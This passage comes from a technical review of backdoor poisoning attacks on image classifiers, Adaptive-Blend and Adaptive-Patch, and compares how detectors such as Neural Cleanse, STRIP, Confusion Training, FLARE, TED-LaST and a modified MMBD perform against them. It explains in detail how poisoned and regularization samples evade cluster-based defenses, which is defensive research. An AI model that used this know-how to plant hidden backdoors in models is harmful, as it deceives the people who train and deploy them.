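| Fine-Pruning | Attack success afterwards | 78.1% | 77.5% | 88.9% | 99.5% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Attack success afterwards | 4.9% | 9.5% | 3.1% | 19.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success afterwards | 87.5% | 72.4% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Poisoned share of isolated images | 0.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| STRIP on training data | Payload removed | 17.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% | 21.3% |
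| STRIP at test time | Triggered images flagged | 14.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Fine-Pruning and Anti-Backdoor Learning also failed against the simple attacks, so their results provide no evidence about the adaptive design. Fine-Pruning also reduced clean accuracy to between 77% and 81%. Neural Attention Distillation greatly weakened all four attacks, although Adaptive-Patch still succeeded almost a fifth of the time. This defense also lowered clean accuracy, by around ten percentage points, and it requires clean images.

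Neural Cleanse stopped Adaptive-Patch almost completely, with clean accuracy still at 89.2%. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, argues that if a trigger sends every image to the target class, the smallest pattern that does so can be no larger than the trigger. A patch attack that succeeds on 97.5% of images therefore leaves a small pattern for Neural Cleanse to find, however well the latent representations of poisoned and clean images are mixed.

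Blend's trigger covers the whole image, so the target class need not have an unusually small pattern. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) had already identified the Hello Kitty trigger as a weakness of this approach. Neural Cleanse therefore failed against plain Blend too, and Adaptive-Blend evaded it more because of the type of trigger than because of the adaptive changes.

STRIP, the detection method by Gao and colleagues, caught Adaptive-Patch far more often at test time than in the training data. When Qi and colleagues set it to flag about 10% of clean images, it removed 21.3% of the payload samples from the training data but flagged 99.9% of triggered images at test time. A single faint patch in a training image has only a limited effect on the prediction, so overlaying another picture can easily change it. The attack succeeds at test time because it uses a stronger trigger, two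 opaque patches that dominate the prediction, but this also makes it easy to detect because the prediction stays the same whatever picture STRIP overlays.

An attacker can choose a less conspicuous test trigger. Qi and colleagues tried several, and both STRIP's detection rate and the attack's success rate fell as the trigger became weaker. The trigger that STRIP almost never flagged failed on most images.

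Adaptive-Blend avoided STRIP even at full strength. STRIP flagged 7.4% of the attack's triggered test images, less than the 10% of clean images it flagged by mistake. But STRIP also missed most of plain Blend's triggered images, flagging only 14.3%, presumably because overlaying another picture dilutes a faint trigger along with the rest of the image.

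## Detectors designed to withstand the two attacks

The four cluster-based detectors start from a network that the defender has trained normally. An attacker who knows this can choose poisoned data that leave few traces in such a network. Later detectors either change the training or look for the trigger outside the last layer's clusters.

### Confusion Training

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, changed the training. Four of the six authors had also designed Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, and the paper appeared in 2023 at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference. Their method, Confusion Training, produces a network that cannot learn what a deer looks like but can still learn the trigger. The defender needs a small set of clean images, 2,000 by default, and proceeds as follows:

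1. Train a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way.
2. Continue for 6,000 steps. Each step uses a batch of suspect images with their given labels and a batch of clean images with random wrong labels. The loss is [ℓ(suspect) + (λ − 1)·ℓ(mislabeled)]/λ with λ = 20, so the wrong labels get 19 times as much weight.
3. Keep the half of the suspect data that the network fits best, and repeat the first two steps on it. Later rounds keep less, and the sixth and last uses only one image in 100.
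4. Find the classes in which the images that the network fits and those it does not fit form two distinct groups. In those classes, remove every image whose label the network still predicts.

The wrong labels change at every step because a network could memorize fixed ones. If it did, it would also memorize the suspect data, and the method would flag everything. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so their wrong labels never contradict the rule that the trigger means "deer". The clean images also don't need human labels, because the network from the first step can label them. A backdoor leaves that network's accuracy on clean images intact.

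The repeated rounds concentrate the poison. If an attacker plants 150 payload samples among 50,000 images and all 150 are still among the 500 images left in the last round, their share of the data rises from 0.3% to 30%.

Regularization samples probably offer little protection here because their labels are true. A network that can't use ordinary features can't predict those labels, which are spread over all the classes. If half of the triggered images in CIFAR-10 keep their true labels, about 55% of all triggered images have the target label and about 5% have each of the other nine, so the target class is the best guess for any image with the trigger.

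On CIFAR-10, Confusion Training removed 96.2% of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples and 96.0% of Adaptive-Patch's, while wrongly removing 3.5% and 2.8% of the clean samples, respectively. After retraining, Adaptive-Blend's success rate fell from 84.8% to 2.2% and Adaptive-Patch's from 100% to 1.4%. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The procedure took 150 minutes on one graphics card, about twice as long as Spectral Signatures.

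With a smaller set of clean images to work from, the method discards much more clean training data. With 250 clean images, it removed 92.7% of Adaptive-Blend's payload and 84.3% of Adaptive-Patch's, but the sacrifice rates rose to 21.4% and 17.2%. Each CIFAR-10 class holds 10% of the data, so a rate of 21.4% means the method removed images from at least two clean classes in some runs. Even so, neither attack succeeded more than 2.1% of the time after retraining, and accuracy stayed above 91%. The method would also have removed 12.5% of a training set that contained no poison.

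Confusion Training was reliable with ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which Qi and colleagues found harder to train. This restricts the defender only mildly, because they can clean the data with one network and then train another on it.

A more serious weakness is that Confusion Training assumes the network can still learn the backdoor without ordinary features. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger moves each image from its class to the next, so the network needs ordinary features to recognize the original class. Qi and colleagues tested such an attack with 1% of the data poisoned and still removed 86.6% of the payload. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) poisoned 10% of the data, and Confusion Training removed only 4.1%. The tests also differed in other ways, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch don't exploit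 this weakness, because they use a single target class.

### The original detectors on ResNet-18

Qi and colleagues also reran the four cluster-based detectors on a standard ResNet-18. It has 11.2 million parameters, compared with 270,000 in the ResNet-20 of the original experiments. The table shows the share of payload samples removed:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, plain Blend | CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch | GTSRB, Adaptive-Blend | GTSRB, Adaptive-Patch |
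|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 91.8% | 51.6% | 1.1% | 43.4% | 64.7% |
| Activation Clustering | 65.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCAn | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 100.0% | 90.2% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Confusion Training | 100.0% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 98.3% | 94.2% |

The ResNet-18 results for SCAn are better evidence for the adaptive design than the original ResNet-20 results, in which SCAn missed plain Blend too. On ResNet-18, SCAn caught nearly all of plain Blend's payload samples and none of Adaptive-Blend's, although both attacks used 150. Activation Clustering showed the same contrast, but its result for plain Blend varied widely between runs.

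SPECTRE, which had caught few or none of either attack's poisoned samples on ResNet-20, did far better with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It removed enough poisoned samples to cut Adaptive-Blend's success rate to 3.9% and Adaptive-Patch's to 1.1%. Qi and colleagues also plotted Adaptive-Blend's latent representations for both networks and saw much stronger separation between poisoned and clean samples in ResNet-18.

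Larger networks do not consistently restore latent separation. VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2 are also much larger than ResNet-20, but SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned samples from either attack on them. It also removed none on GTSRB, even with the same ResNet-18. The length of the latent representation doesn't explain the difference between ResNet-18 and VGG-16, since both use 512 numbers.

The retest changed two things besides the network. One was that SPECTRE cleaned the highest-scoring half of the classes (five on CIFAR-10) instead of only the top one. Its earlier elimination rates of zero probably came from picking the wrong class, so this change alone could have raised the rate.

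The number of regularization samples also changed. According to the list of settings, Adaptive-Patch had one for every payload sample and Adaptive-Blend had two, the reverse of the original experiments. Adaptive-Patch had fewer than before, which may be part of the reason SPECTRE detected it. This can't explain the result for Adaptive-Blend, which had more than before. In an earlier test on ResNet-20 with the same number of regularization samples, 300, SPECTRE removed none of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples. The main possible explanations left are the network and the rule for choosing classes, and the retest can't separate their effects.

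The same tests included a detector that examines each image's frequency spectrum instead of its latent representation. It applies a ready-made classifier to the spectrum, where artificial patterns often leave traces. On CIFAR-10 it removed 78.0% of Adaptive-Blend's payload samples, which cut that attack's success rate to 20.5%. It removed 65.3% of Adaptive-Patch's payload samples, but the attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time, which fits the earlier finding that Adaptive-Patch needs few of them. On GTSRB the detector also removed a third of the clean images.

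Another defense, DBD, avoids the problem by first learning features from the images without their labels, so the false labels can't influence the features. It reduced both attacks' success rates on CIFAR-10 to below 3%, but two other kinds of attack still succeeded almost 90% of the time.

### Inspecting data, inputs and whole networks

Three newer detectors inspect different things. FLARE cleans training data, as Confusion Training does. TED-LaST checks the inputs to a deployed network, and Class Subspace Orthogonalization checks whether a trained network has a backdoor. A higher score for one therefore doesn't mean that it is better than the others.

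FLARE examines every hidden layer because poisoned and clean images may separate in some layers and not in others. In an all-to-all version of BadNet, for example, Hou and colleagues saw two groups in the shallow and middle layers that largely merged in the deeper ones. FLARE takes the most unusual activation from every feature map, reduces the resulting values to a few dimensions, and divides the whole dataset into two clusters. The poisoned cluster should be the one that stays intact over the wider range of densities, because its images share a trigger.

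Deep layers separate clean images into clusters by class, which complicates detection. FLARE therefore drops the last layers one by one until the clean images form a single stable cluster. It does not require the defender to supply any clean images.

FLARE removed 92.1% of Adaptive-Patch's payload samples on CIFAR-10, with a sacrifice rate of 1.05%. But Hou and colleagues tested it at a poisoning rate of 10%, or about 5,000 images, whereas the original experiment used 150 payload samples. More poison makes clusters easier to find, and in tests by Tajalli and colleagues the attack already worked poorly on CIFAR-10 at 5%. The result is therefore weak evidence that FLARE can detect the attack in its stealthy form.

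It also doesn't show whether the cleaned data would be safe. About 395 payload samples would remain, more than twice as many as the original attack needed, although the remaining regularization samples would weaken their effect. Hou and colleagues also got nearly perfect results at lower poisoning rates, but they only tested rates down to 2%, and only on simpler attacks.

Mo and colleagues designed TED-LaST to track an input through a network's layers. At each layer, the defender ranks a set of clean reference images by their distance from the input and records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. An image of a deer usually has another deer image close by at every layer. A truck image that the trigger causes the model to classify as a deer is close to other trucks in the early layers and closer to deer in the later ones, so its ranks change more.

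TED-LaST's predecessor, TED, compared each input's path through the network's layers with those of clean images from all classes. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch inputs could go undetected because their paths could fall within this broad normal range. TED-LaST compares an input only with clean images from its predicted class. It also gives more weight to the layers in which that class stands out most clearly from the others.

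Mo and colleagues tested both versions on ResNet-20 with 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean inputs. They report precision, the share of flagged inputs that had the trigger, and the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of triggered inputs caught. On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST had a precision of 94.0% and an F1 score of 93.7% against Adaptive-Blend, and 94.8% and 92.9% against Adaptive-Patch. These figures imply that it caught about 93% of the triggered inputs for Adaptive-Blend and 91% for Adaptive-Patch, while TED caught about 57% and 70%. On GTSRB, TED-LaST caught at least 97% for both attacks.

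TED-LaST's high precision depends on half of the test inputs having the trigger. Its threshold flags about 5% of clean inputs, so if only one input in 1,000 had the trigger, fewer than 2% of the flagged inputs would have it. The method also requires 200 correctly labeled clean images per class, or 8,600 for the 43 classes of GTSRB. Detecting triggered inputs at test time is also easier than cleaning training data, because the attacker uses the stronger trigger at test time.

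TED-LaST's comparison with STRIP, an older detector, is hard to reconcile with the original experiments. The figures imply that STRIP caught only about 1% of Adaptive-Patch's test inputs at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. In the original experiments, it caught 99.9% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The different thresholds seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, so TED-LaST's advantage over STRIP may depend on how each group ran the test.

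Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, inspect a trained network without its training data. They start from MMBD, a detector that searches, for each class, for an artificial input that gives the class the largest possible lead over all others. The target class of a backdoor should have an unusually large lead, because the search can exploit the trigger. But a clean class with very distinctive features can also have a large lead, and so hide a weak backdoor. They therefore keep the search away from the normal features of each class.

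The reasoning is simplest for a linear classifier, which gives input y the score w·y for a class with weight vector w:

- For a clean class, assume that w is a weighted sum of the class's training examples. If y must be orthogonal to all of those examples, w·y is zero.
- For the target class, w also includes a term αb, where b is an example with the trigger. The part of αb that is orthogonal to the clean examples, b⊥, remains available to the search. The best y of length 1 then gives a score of ‖b⊥‖, which is greater than zero.

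Only the target class keeps a positive score, however distinctive the other classes are. Real networks are not linear, so Yang and colleagues use a softer version, which estimates each class's normal features from ten clean images and penalizes the search when the features of its artificial input resemble them.

The modified MMBD detected the attack and identified the correct target class in 98% of its trials on networks with Adaptive-Blend. It correctly identified clean CIFAR-10 networks as clean 96% of the time. Yang and colleagues give no matching figure for the unmodified MMBD on Adaptive-Blend, so it is unclear how much the modification contributed.

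This method still assumes a kind of latent separation, because the trigger's features must differ from the normal features of the target class. Its success fits the original finding that Adaptive-Blend reduces the difference between poisoned and clean images but does not remove it. Yang and colleagues tried to violate this assumption by using a trigger made from pieces of a dog's face and making "dog" the target class. Accuracy was 100% when the trigger was faint and 90% at an opacity of 0.8, where the dog's features were easy to see.

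In another test, correctly labeled images hurt detection more, lowering its accuracy from 96% to 70%. Yang and colleagues used BadNet to make a model classify triggered images of one class as another, then added triggered images from the remaining classes with their true labels.

### Why every detector needs an assumption

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no detector can work without assumptions about the data or the attack. Classical methods for removing corrupted data rely on some knowledge of how clean data are distributed, which nobody has for photographs. Without it, a trigger can't be distinguished from the many natural features that also appear in some images and help predict their labels.

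They support the argument with examples from ImageNet. When they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone, the trained network became more likely to classify other images as cats if they contained a hat. The poisoned pictures looked at least somewhat realistic, and every label was correct. A network trained on the original data can also classify a picture as a tennis ball when one is added to it, so the ball works as a trigger even though there are no poisoned examples to find.

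This argument also applies to Confusion Training, which relies on its clean images representing ordinary data well. Qi and colleagues attribute the higher sacrifice rates with 250 images to a poorer match with that data. If a rare but natural feature is missing from the clean images, the method may not be able to distinguish it from a trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as a yes-or-no property of an image. For images with the feature, g(k) is the average margin by which networks favor the given label when the training data contain exactly k other examples of the feature. The feature's strength is s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k), the increase in that margin from one more example.

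To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabeled those images as one class and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. Their detector removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. They prove guarantees for it under their assumption and report that it works against a range of standard attacks.

The case for the assumption is that a successful trigger must have a large effect on the network. If a natural feature had a larger effect, it would make a better backdoor, and there would be no basis for a detector to single out the trigger instead.

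This reasoning may not hold for Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch. The definition of a feature depends only on the image, so the examples that contain the trigger include the regularization samples. Adding a payload sample should make the other payload samples easier for a network to fit and the regularization samples harder to fit. Adding a regularization sample should do the opposite. These effects partly cancel when averaged over all images with the trigger, so the trigger's measured strength could be low.

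The link between an attack's success and its trigger's strength in the training data also weakens. Khaddaj and colleagues define an attack as using the same trigger in training and at test time. The two adaptive attacks use a stronger trigger at test time, so it could control a network's predictions then without being the strongest feature in the training data. Both points follow from the definitions, not from experiments. Measuring s(k) for the trigger in a dataset poisoned with Adaptive-Blend would test them directly.
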